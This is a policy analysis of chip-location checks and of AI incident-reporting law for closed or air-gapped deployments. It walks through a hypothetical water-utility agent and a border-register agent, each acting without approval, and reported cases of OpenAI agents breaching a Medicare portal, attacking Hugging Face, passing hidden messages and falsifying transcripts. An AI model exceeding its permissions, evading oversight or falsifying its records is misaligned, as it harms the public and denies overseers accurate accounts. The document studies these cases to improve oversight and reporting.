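One way to check is to measure how long a chip takes to answer. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that proves its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

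distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending it a request. The chip is at most 900 kilometres from the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network could also have delayed it.

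Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the method's developers have demonstrated it on NVIDIA H100s. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software that can estimate a chip's location in a similar way, but customers choose whether to install it.

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to impose the requirement, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A House committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that it would also order a study of further safeguards and make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion.

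Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

An air-gapped site cannot respond to a server in another city, so an inspector could bring a trusted server into the building or read the chips' serial numbers. Either check would confirm that the chips were present that day, and the law would have to set how often inspectors repeat the visit.

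### Cost, secrecy and sovereignty

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that location tracking cannot work on a large scale, that honest companies would bear most of the cost, and that smugglers would evade it. The demonstrations on H100s weaken the first claim, but they fall far short of checking millions of chips. Hoefer's better argument is that a chip's location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore may be serving an American or a Chinese company. The November rule's customer checks address that problem, though they depend on customers answering honestly.

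Equipment is a minor part of the cost of monitoring inside a site. Staff to investigate discrepancies and lawyers to trace the owners of every customer will probably cost far more. Reading the chips' standard sensors takes no measurable computing time, but Rahman and Tajdari report that a more detailed method, recording each small program the chip runs, adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time.

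Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that location functions could create weaknesses in the systems that use the chips, including those of allied countries. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that delay-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. These checks need no satellite receiver or access to what the chip is computing, but they do need a network connection and software that answers outside requests, and an intelligence agency may refuse both.

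Compute figures can reveal secrets, as request counts can, but some checks do not need daily figures. The example site would take 126 days to reach one third of 10^25 operations, so a monthly total is enough to show it approaching that amount. Detecting the rhythm of training requires several readings a second, but a national authority could analyse them on site and release only the result.

The sovereignty objection is harder to answer. A country may have chosen an isolated site to avoid depending on the United States, and then find that the US government wants to know where its chips are and who uses them. It may also fear that a location check will later become a way to switch the chips off, and the bill's study of further safeguards is unlikely to reassure it. The Center for AI Safety argues that without location checks the bureau would have to restrict exports more broadly, so the checks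 would let American companies sell more chips abroad. That may persuade a country that wants more chips, but the country would still depend on the United States.

A host country can do some of the counting itself. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister announced that the country's data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysian officials could use these figures to compare inventory with electricity use, as described above. They could then tell the US government whether the figures agreed without sharing them, but the US government would have to trust their answer.

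## Who must report an incident, to whom and by when

When someone discovers a failure at a closed site, for example through logs, usage counts or attestation reports, reporting laws determine whether anyone has to tell an authority. In the EU, the duty falls mainly on the company that supplied the AI system and on the developer of the underlying model. In California, and from January 2027 in New York, it falls on the developers of the largest models. Nearly all the deadlines start when the responsible company learns of the incident, so a developer that cannot see what happens at a site may never have a deadline to meet.

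### The duties in December 2026

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers high-risk AI systems, such as tools that help officials assess asylum claims. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, but sets no fixed number of days for reporting. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which model providers can follow to comply with the Act, sets these deadlines in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

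| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | The system's provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | Authority of the country where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but probably binds nobody before 2 December 2027 |
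| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer | Provider first, then importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | The model's provider | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
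| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Providers that signed the Code | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | First report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
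| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The border-register case could qualify if officials unlawfully refused asylum because of the false date. If the caseworker corrected the date before anyone relied on it, the event would be a near miss, which has no reporting deadline. The Code calls for data on near misses only when they appear connected to a serious incident.

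The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights. The Act's definition does not mention such breaches, so an attack that caused none of the four results it lists might be subject only to the Code's voluntary deadline. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

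SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined roughly as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The register case meets none of these conditions. New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely but kept its shorter deadline.

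A California report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could therefore report an incident at a closed site without seeing any prompts.

### Did the Digital Omnibus postpone Article 73?

Published accounts disagree about when the EU's incident-reporting rules for high-risk AI take effect. When negotiators reached a provisional deal on the Omnibus in May 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules that the EU would delay. But *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology laws, records that Article 73, which covers incident reporting, began to apply on 2 August 2026 for AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices.

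The final text of the Omnibus, which the European Union published in July 2026, supports the date in the database. It postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX and so still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. For Annex I products, the Omnibus brought the reporting duty forward by a year, since the original Act had delayed all obligations connected with those products until August 2027.

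But Article 73 currently applies to almost no systems, because it binds providers of high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts older systems from Article 73 and the logging duties as long as they remain unchanged. This exemption is open to every system on sale in December 2026, because the high-risk rules start later.

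The most defensible reading is that the Omnibus left Article 73 in force but removed nearly everything it could apply to until December 2027, or later for unchanged older systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) takes 2 December 2027 as the cut-off for the uses listed in Annex III, which fits with the Omnibus being meant to give providers more time. An authority could still object that different parts of Chapter III start on different dates and that Article 111(2) does not specify which date applies.

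Article 55 is unaffected. If the border-register incident happened today, the ministry's supplier would probably not have to report it under Article 73. The model's developer might have to report it under Article 55, if the model poses systemic risk and the developer found out about the incident.

### The Commission's guidance

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date, published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and accepted comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but at the end of May the Commission's page still had only the draft. There has been no clear sign of a final version since.

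Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, say the guidelines become binding in August 2026. That overstates their legal force, since the duty to report comes from the Act and the guidelines only explain it. The paper argues more convincingly that the draft guidelines assume one AI system causes one event, whereas harm can build up through many interactions between systems.

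Closed sites make this problem worse. Suppose an agent in the interior ministry sends a false date to the welfare agency, whose own agent then stops a family's payments. The interior ministry's log shows a routine message, and the welfare agency's log shows a decision that was correct for the date it received. Neither organisation can recognise the incident from its own records.

### From the deployer to the developer

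Once Article 26(5) applies, a deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to tell the system's provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The provider investigates and files the Article 73 report. The deployer must file the report itself if it cannot reach the provider, which under the Commission's draft guidance means that the provider has not answered within 24 hours.

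The 24-hour wait for a vendor's reply matters most when the reporting deadline is short. Suppose an AI system at an electricity company causes serious and irreversible disruption to the grid. The company discovers the cause at 6 p.m. on Friday and calls the vendor, but nobody answers. If the vendor still hasn't replied by 6 p.m. on Saturday, the company has to report the incident itself, with only 24 hours of the two-day period left. It should therefore start writing the report while it waits. The EU AI Act allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one.

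After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. At a closed site, the ministry's own administrators are more likely than the provider to make such a change, for example by reinstalling the model. The rule does not bind them, so the ministry's contract or internal procedures should apply it to them.

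Article 26 is in one of the postponed sections, so deployers do not yet have a duty under the Act to tell providers about incidents. Even after December 2027, the company that trained the model may not hear about an incident. If Google supplies both the assistant and the model, the ministry's notice goes to the company that trained the model. But if a local software firm builds an asylum tool on a Mistral model, the ministry has to tell the local firm, and nothing in Articles 26 or 73 requires that firm to tell Mistral. If the ministry itself turned a general assistant into an asylum tool, it may count as the provider and have to report to the authority directly. Again, Mistral would not hear about the incident unless a contract required the ministry to tell it, although only Mistral could correct the model for all its other customers.

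Which authority receives the report depends on the system. For police, asylum and border tools, member states must choose their data-protection authority or a body with similar independence. For most systems whose provider also developed the model, the provider reports to the AI Office under the Omnibus. The AI Office then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American developer with a representative in Dublin supplied a Polish ministry, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority, and the Polish authority would rely mainly on the ministry's own notice.

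The AI Office can fine a provider under its supervision for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including the reporting duty. The Act's list of breaches that national authorities can fine does not name Article 73, so fines for reporting late to a national authority may depend on national law.

### The Code's timetable

A signatory's first report under the Code must give the dates of the incident, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The signatory must also describe what it has done and what it recommends the authorities do. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

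Suppose a developer learns that someone at a customer's site has used its model in a serious cyberattack, and the parties resolve the incident 95 days later. If the developer sends each report on the last permitted day, the timetable is:

- Day 5: first report
- Days 33, 61 and 89: updates
- Day 95: resolution
- Day 155: final report

If the site deletes prompts after 30 days, the inputs that the final report should describe could disappear before the first update. A recital in the Code says that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a signatory hears of it, and that companies therefore need to set up record-keeping beforehand. Signatories must keep their own incident documentation for at least five years, but the Code cannot require a ministry to keep its logs.

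A developer without access to the logs can still comply, because signatories report "to the best of their knowledge" and state what information is missing. A report on an incident at an air-gapped site could contain a date, a description of the harm and a list of unknowns. It would alert the AI Office, which could ask the national authority to look at the site's records.

The experts who chaired the drafting of this chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that refused to sign, as Meta did in 2025, still has to report under Article 55, but with no fixed timetable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

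### What the Code asks when someone else hosts the model

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires "appropriate" monitoring after a model's release. Signatories must gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. A signatory that provides or deploys an AI system containing its own model must monitor the model as part of that system. The Code sets no equivalent rule for systems that other companies build and run.

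Google supplies the whole Gemini system that a ministry installs, so it arguably has to monitor the model inside that system even though the ministry owns the machines. Mistral would have no such specific duty for a tool that a local firm built on its model, but it would still have to look for information about the model's effects by other means.

The European Commission lists eleven examples of monitoring methods. Signatories must "take into account" the list but need not use every method. Most work without access to a customer's traffic. These include collecting feedback from users, offering anonymous reporting channels and incident forms, paying for reports of flaws, talking to affected groups, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs needs the site's cooperation, as does monitoring a model's hidden reasoning while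 customers use it.

A developer could therefore comply without seeing anything inside a closed site. Whether that is "appropriate" should depend on the risk. For a model that translates letters, a reporting form and an annual call to the customer may be enough. For an agent that can write to government databases, a developer would find it harder to defend its monitoring if it never asked for incident codes or alarm counts. The Code mentions agreements with licensees and companies that build on the model as one way to get this information, but requires no particular clause.

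The measure also requires developers to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. As with bug bounties, a flaw the evaluators find may also exist in the ministry's copy, but they would not learn whether anyone there had exploited it.

### When the deadline starts

Suppose the full rules apply and the agent changes the border register on 1 March 2028. The lawyer complains on 10 April, and on 20 April the ministry finds the tool call in its log and recognises a serious incident. It tells the provider the next day, and the provider has until 6 May to report. If the provider reports on 6 May, everyone has met their deadlines, even though the report comes 66 days after the error. If the lawyer had not noticed the wrong date, no deadline would have started.

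Article 73 is somewhat unclear about whose knowledge starts the 15-day period, which runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The deployer's knowledge probably counts only when the deployer has to file the report itself. The same phrase appears in the provision on who may submit an incomplete first report, where it clearly means whichever of the two is reporting. But the wording could also mean that the provider's period starts on 20 April, when the ministry understands what happened. If the ministry then told the provider nothing for three weeks, the provider would miss the deadline before learning of the incident.

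The Code's periods can start later still, because they run from when a signatory becomes aware that its *model* was involved. A developer might read that hackers had attacked a ministry but not know whether they had used its model. The Code also covers cases where the developer only suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood", but a developer that wanted to delay could argue that suspicion is not awareness and so does not start the period. The better reading is that a reasonable suspicion does start it, because otherwise the words about suspicion would have little effect.

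California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's governor described that state's 72-hour period as starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred. In both states, a developer that has no access to the deployed model and receives no reports from its customer has no way to learn of an incident.

The deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident because nobody can report an event they don't know about, and a deadline that ran from the event itself would punish an honest company whose customer didn't tell it. But the rule also gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. A developer that receives weekly alarm counts takes on work and legal risk that a competitor avoids by not asking for them.

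### Do tracking duties and reporting channels close the gap?

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents as well as report them. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data actively and systematically, although in practice it faces the same delay as Article 73. An authority could use these duties against a developer that had chosen not to know about incidents. It would need to prove only that the developer had made no reasonable effort to find out about them, not that it knew of a particular one.

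This only partly closes the gap. A developer that asked for reports and was refused has a good defence, because neither article gives it a right to enter the site or read the logs. Article 72 also excludes sensitive operational data held by police and other law-enforcement deployers. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, and could use it to explain what a provider should do when its customer's network is closed.

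The Code also requires signatories to search outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases. These searches would find a power failure that made the news, but rarely a wrong date in an asylum file. Signatories must also help customers, users and others report incidents by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available", and a web address in the installation manual might be enough to meet this requirement.

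A reporting channel helps only if someone at the site notices the failure, connects it with the model and is free to speak. The caseworker in the register case might report the failure if secrecy rules allowed it. A staff member who used the model to write malware would not report it, and colleagues might never find out. Channels to the authorities let people report without going through their employer. The AI Office opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, and SB 53 requires California to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public.

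EU data-protection law handles this division of knowledge better. A company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer's own deadline then starts. The AI Act has no such rule for a company that only hosts a model. The local operator of a sovereign cloud might see every alarm from the filter and still have no duty under the Act to tell the ministry, the developer or the authority. A similar duty for hosts would help in sovereign clouds, but a ministry that runs its own machines has no separate host, so the law would have to require the ministry itself to inform the model's developer.

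### Who falls outside the reporting laws

Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems that organisations use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. Article 73 therefore requires no report if such a system causes a death. Because the exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for these purposes, an interior ministry that used one installation for both counter-terrorism and asylum claims would still have to follow the Act for the asylum work.

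The model developer's position is less clear, because Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. A developer that sells the same systemic-risk model to civilian and military customers keeps its Article 55 duties for the model. But the Act defines a serious incident as an incident of an AI system, so the developer could argue that an event in an excluded military system does not count. Even if the event did count, secrecy would restrict what the developer could report. The Code lets signatories redact their general reports on a model where national-security laws require it, but for incident reports it mentions only redactions that other EU law requires.

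Open-weight models have no general exemption from Article 55. The developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk must track incidents and report those it learns of, even though it may not know who runs the model. An organisation that hosts the model on its own infrastructure has no duty to report under Article 73 unless it uses the model in a high-risk system. A private person who runs the model for personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act. The Act also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

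Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a report to the authority of the member state "where that incident occurred", so there is no authority to receive a report of an incident confined to a ministry in Singapore. Article 55 has no such limit. If a developer sells a systemic-risk model in the EU and learns that the same model has caused deaths in Singapore, it has good reason to report them, because a European customer could suffer the same failure. The AI Office has not publicly settled whether the developer must do so.

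American state laws make exceptions for the federal government. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. If the Pentagon's contract forbade OpenAI to disclose an incident on a classified network, OpenAI would probably not violate SB 53 by obeying it.

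### Other deadlines for the same event

The agent's change to the border register may also be a personal data breach. The GDPR's definition includes a security failure that leads to the unlawful alteration of personal data, which covers a planted instruction that rewrites an applicant's record. The ministry would have 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Police forces have the same deadline under the Law Enforcement Directive. The Omnibus did not change this. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that data-protection law still applies alongside the Act.

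Cybersecurity law can require even faster reporting. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, many public bodies and companies in important sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Public bodies that work mainly on defence, national security or law enforcement are exempt. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. This rule could apply to the vendor of an on-premises AI product.

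These periods also start when the party that must report becomes aware of the incident, but several of them apply to the organisation that runs the system, which is more likely than the developer to notice an incident. In December 2026, the data-protection authority would therefore probably be the first to hear about the border register incident. Its form would cover the people affected and the data involved, and the ministry might not think to mention which model had made the change.

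## How an event at a closed site becomes a report

An event at a closed site reaches an authority and the model's other users only if people complete eight steps: detecting the event, preserving evidence, triaging the event locally, notifying the operator and developer, reporting to the authority, investigating, correcting the problem, and warning other sites. Legal deadlines cover only some of these steps.

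Two incidents from 2026 provide evidence on how long the steps take and what records they need. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither involved an on-premises deployment. OpenAI ran the agents itself and held most of the records, so its investigators did not have to negotiate access to a customer's building. Investigators at a closed site would have to do so, but they would usually have far fewer records to search.

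Suppose a European water company runs an AI agent on an air-gapped network. A local supplier built the system on another company's model. The agent schedules the pumps to save electricity and can change their settings, but its instructions require an engineer's approval before it stops a main pump. At 2:10 one Tuesday morning, a faulty sensor indicates that a reservoir is full, and the agent stops two main pumps without asking. About 40,000 homes lose water pressure. Eleven other utilities run the same version of the system.

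### Noticing the event and keeping the evidence

The pressure alarm sounds within minutes, but it points to the pumps, not the agent. The engineer on shift decides what kind of problem this is and may replace the broken sensor without looking further. To prevent this, the control room could display the agent's commands next to the pump alarms. If the engineer had restarted the pumps before anyone lost water, the event would have been a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries collect theirs systematically.

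In the Medicare case, both the victim and the developer missed the event when it happened. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI found the event only after the attack on Hugging Face, when it searched its records for misbehaviour by its models. That review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

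An air-gapped site would have to do such a search itself, and keep its records long enough for the search to find the incident. OpenAI had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, and a site that deleted its prompts after 30 days would have found nothing.

Once someone suspects the agent, the site should save all the agent's logs and the pump controllers' log. The shift supervisor needs authority to do this without asking anyone, because the operations staff will want to restart everything, which can clear the server's memory. Repairs can also destroy evidence.

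*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an inquiry into OpenAI's agents by METR, which evaluates AI models, with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In June, the agents had been leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages. On 6 July, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy for security reasons, which erased the messages. METR saw only one agent's transcript from before that date.

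The surviving transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for single actions, so METR had to reconstruct those times and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. At the water company, an investigator without exact times could not show whether the agent's command came before or after the pumps stopped. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The controllers' log is therefore an important second source, because the agent cannot write to it.

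### Triage and notice

In triage, the duty engineer and a security officer decide whether the agent contributed to the event, whether the danger is ongoing and whether other sites could have the same problem. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI industry has no standard scale for ranking incidents, so two utilities could rate the same event differently. Delaying a report until the cause is certain may be a more common mistake. The engineer needs only a reasonable suspicion to notify the supplier, and can mark the cause as unknown.

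The dates in the Medicare case show where the delays occurred. Information Age puts the intrusion between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

| Stage of the Medicare case | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| From the internal record to OpenAI's notice | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
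| From the notice to the first person who read it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From the first reading to confirmation of the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| From the notice to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI sent nothing until 83 days after the intrusion, and the prime minister's office didn't learn of it until day 92. The company attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the website was still vulnerable when the agency tested it in September, and anyone else could have exploited it in the meantime. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

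OpenAI's notice was reasonably clear. It described what the model had done, stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI emailed it at 2:42 a.m. to a mailbox where the public reports security problems, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found it in a daily sweep the next afternoon. The agency reported the incident to the national cybersecurity centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI and the government already had contacts that could have sped this up. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email.

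At a closed site the notice travels in the opposite direction, and the likely equivalent of that mailbox is the developer's general support line. The contract should name a duty officer for each of the site, the supplier and the developer, with telephone numbers and a substitute to call if nobody confirms receipt within an hour. If a separate company operates the machines, it should be called first, because it may be about to delete the logs. Staff at an air-gapped site can still report by telephone, but the site's duty officer must have permission in advance to pass on the agreed incident code.

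### What to report when the content is secret

The utility's legal or security officer usually approves the report to the authority. The report may be useless to the authority if the officer treats every detail as secret, and it will be late if the officer waits for a full analysis. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template in which the reporter marks entries that may be uncertain, such as dates and the number of people affected, as known, estimated or unknown. The table adapts this template to the water company and adds the last three rows, which matter particularly at closed sites.

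| Field | The water company's first report |
|---|---|
| Case number and stage | A random number; initial report |
| Start and detection | 2:10 and 2:25 a.m. (known) |
| End | Not yet (agent still out of service) |
| System | Supplier's product and model version 7 (known) |
| Permissions | Agent could change pump settings (known) |
| What happened | Agent stopped two pumps without the required approval (known) |
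| Effect | Loss of pressure in 40,000 homes (estimated); injuries unknown |
| Suspected cause | False sensor reading and a missing technical block (estimated) |
| Current state | Agent disconnected from the pumps (known) |
| Evidence | Logs and a copy of the model saved; secret clearance needed to read them |
| Risk elsewhere | Any site where this version can control equipment |

The report contains no prompts, network diagrams or names of pumping stations. It describes the agent's actions separately from the suspected cause, as Sidhu and colleagues recommend, so the authority can still use the description if the first explanation is wrong. They also point out that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an end date without defining it. The water company could give 2:50 a.m., when the pumps restarted, or the day six weeks later when it installed a corrected model. The template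 by Sidhu and colleagues uses the time when the system returned to normal functioning.

If even the product's name is secret, a national authority can again act as intermediary and send the developer only the model version, the type of failure and a way to ask questions.

Several organisations may report the same event. The water company would tell the cybersecurity authority, the supplier would tell the authority for AI systems, and the developer might tell the EU's AI Office. If each authority counts one incident in its statistics, the same broken sensor will be counted three times. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the authority give the first report an identifier, which the reporter quotes in follow-ups. This links one reporter's documents, but the three authorities would still issue different identifiers for the same event.

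The site should therefore create a random case number during triage and include it in every notice, and everyone who reports the event should quote it. Two authorities could then see that they hold the same case without sharing its details. The developer should add a separate number for the fault. If three utilities suffered the same failure, the authorities would have three case numbers and one fault number, so they could count both the events and their causes. A complaint from a household would have neither number, so someone would have to match it to a case by date and place.

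The EU and California define an incident differently, so even with a shared incident number, the same event may appear in one authority's records and be missing from the other's. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether repeated failures of one model should count as one incident or many. Until authorities agree on this, a rise in reported incidents may reflect a change in how they are counted.

### Investigating with incomplete records

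The site decides who may see its evidence, unless an authority has the power to demand it. Investigators need the records, a runnable copy of the model, and people who know how the site works. METR's inquiry illustrates how large such an investigation can become.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

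OpenAI provided this material in stages. For the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. METR substantially expanded and revised its report after each return visit. A utility that exports only the records its filter flagged would similarly limit what investigators can see. Records from the hours before the failure, and from ordinary nights when the agent did ask for approval, may explain more than the flagged ones.

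Even the fuller data had gaps. METR estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. It also could not establish why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

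After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from running the model to test it under other conditions. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion reached, and whether OpenAI's planned corrections would be effective. METR's report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did and how they cooperated, but it does not identify a root cause. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

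METR had so much text to analyse that it relied heavily on AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and the researchers did not notice for some time. The analysis also used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had given misleading answers. An air-gapped site could easily have the same problem, because the only capable model on site may be the one under investigation. The utility should import a different model for the analysis and have people check the important findings.

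### Corrections and warnings

The utility can make the first correction itself by taking away the agent's access to the pumps. A software block that rejects any pump command without an engineer's approval may follow within days. A retrained model takes longer. Its route into an air-gapped site has six stages:

1. The developer signs the new file and sends its checksum separately.
2. A courier brings the file on a new drive, and staff check the signature and checksum on an isolated machine.
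3. On a spare server, staff run a test that made the old version fail, followed by the site's normal tasks.
4. The operations manager approves the installation and chooses a time when engineers can run the pumps by hand.
5. Staff install the new version and keep a sealed copy of the old one, in case they have to return to it or investigators need it.
6. The duty officer tells the supplier and developer which version is running and whether it passed.

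The test in the third stage matters because a correction may remove one way of misbehaving and leave others. OpenAI's agents caused an outage in the package store on 4 July. OpenAI paused some evaluations, dealt with the weakness that had given agents administrator access, replaced the store, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents were exchanging messages through the new store, and three days later they attacked Hugging Face.

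The affected site and the model may both need correcting. In the Medicare case, the minister for government services asked for the data to move from the old portal to a better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Moving it would not change how OpenAI's agents behave on other websites. Replacing the water company's sensor would not stop the agent from ignoring the approval rule the next time it received a false reading.

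The developer should warn other sites without waiting for a fix. The first warning needs only the affected version, the conditions in which it fails, the fault number and an immediate measure, such as removing write access to equipment. The developer decides what the warning says, but the supplier may hold the customer list. A national authority can forward the warning to sites whose names are secret. For an open-weight model, nobody has a complete list of sites, so the developer has to publish the warning where attackers can also read it. In every other case, the developer should ask the sites for confirmation. If nine of the 11 other utilities confirm, someone can telephone the remaining two.

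### The same night at two utilities

The table shows two versions of the water company example. In the first, the company's contract contains a notice clause, the company preserves its logs, and the developer has a reviewer with the necessary clearance. In the second, none of these is true. All the times are invented.

| Time after the pumps stop | With all three | With none |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Pressure alarm sounds | Pressure alarm sounds |
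| 40 minutes | Engineer restarts the pumps by hand | Engineer restarts the pumps by hand |
| 1 hour | Supervisor disconnects the agent from the pumps, leaves its server on and copies the logs | Engineer restarts the server, which clears its memory, and the agent resumes work |
| 3 hours | Staff match the agent's commands to the pump log and create a case number | Engineer finds the broken sensor and records a sensor fault |
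| 4 hours | Duty officer telephones the supplier and developer | Nobody calls them |
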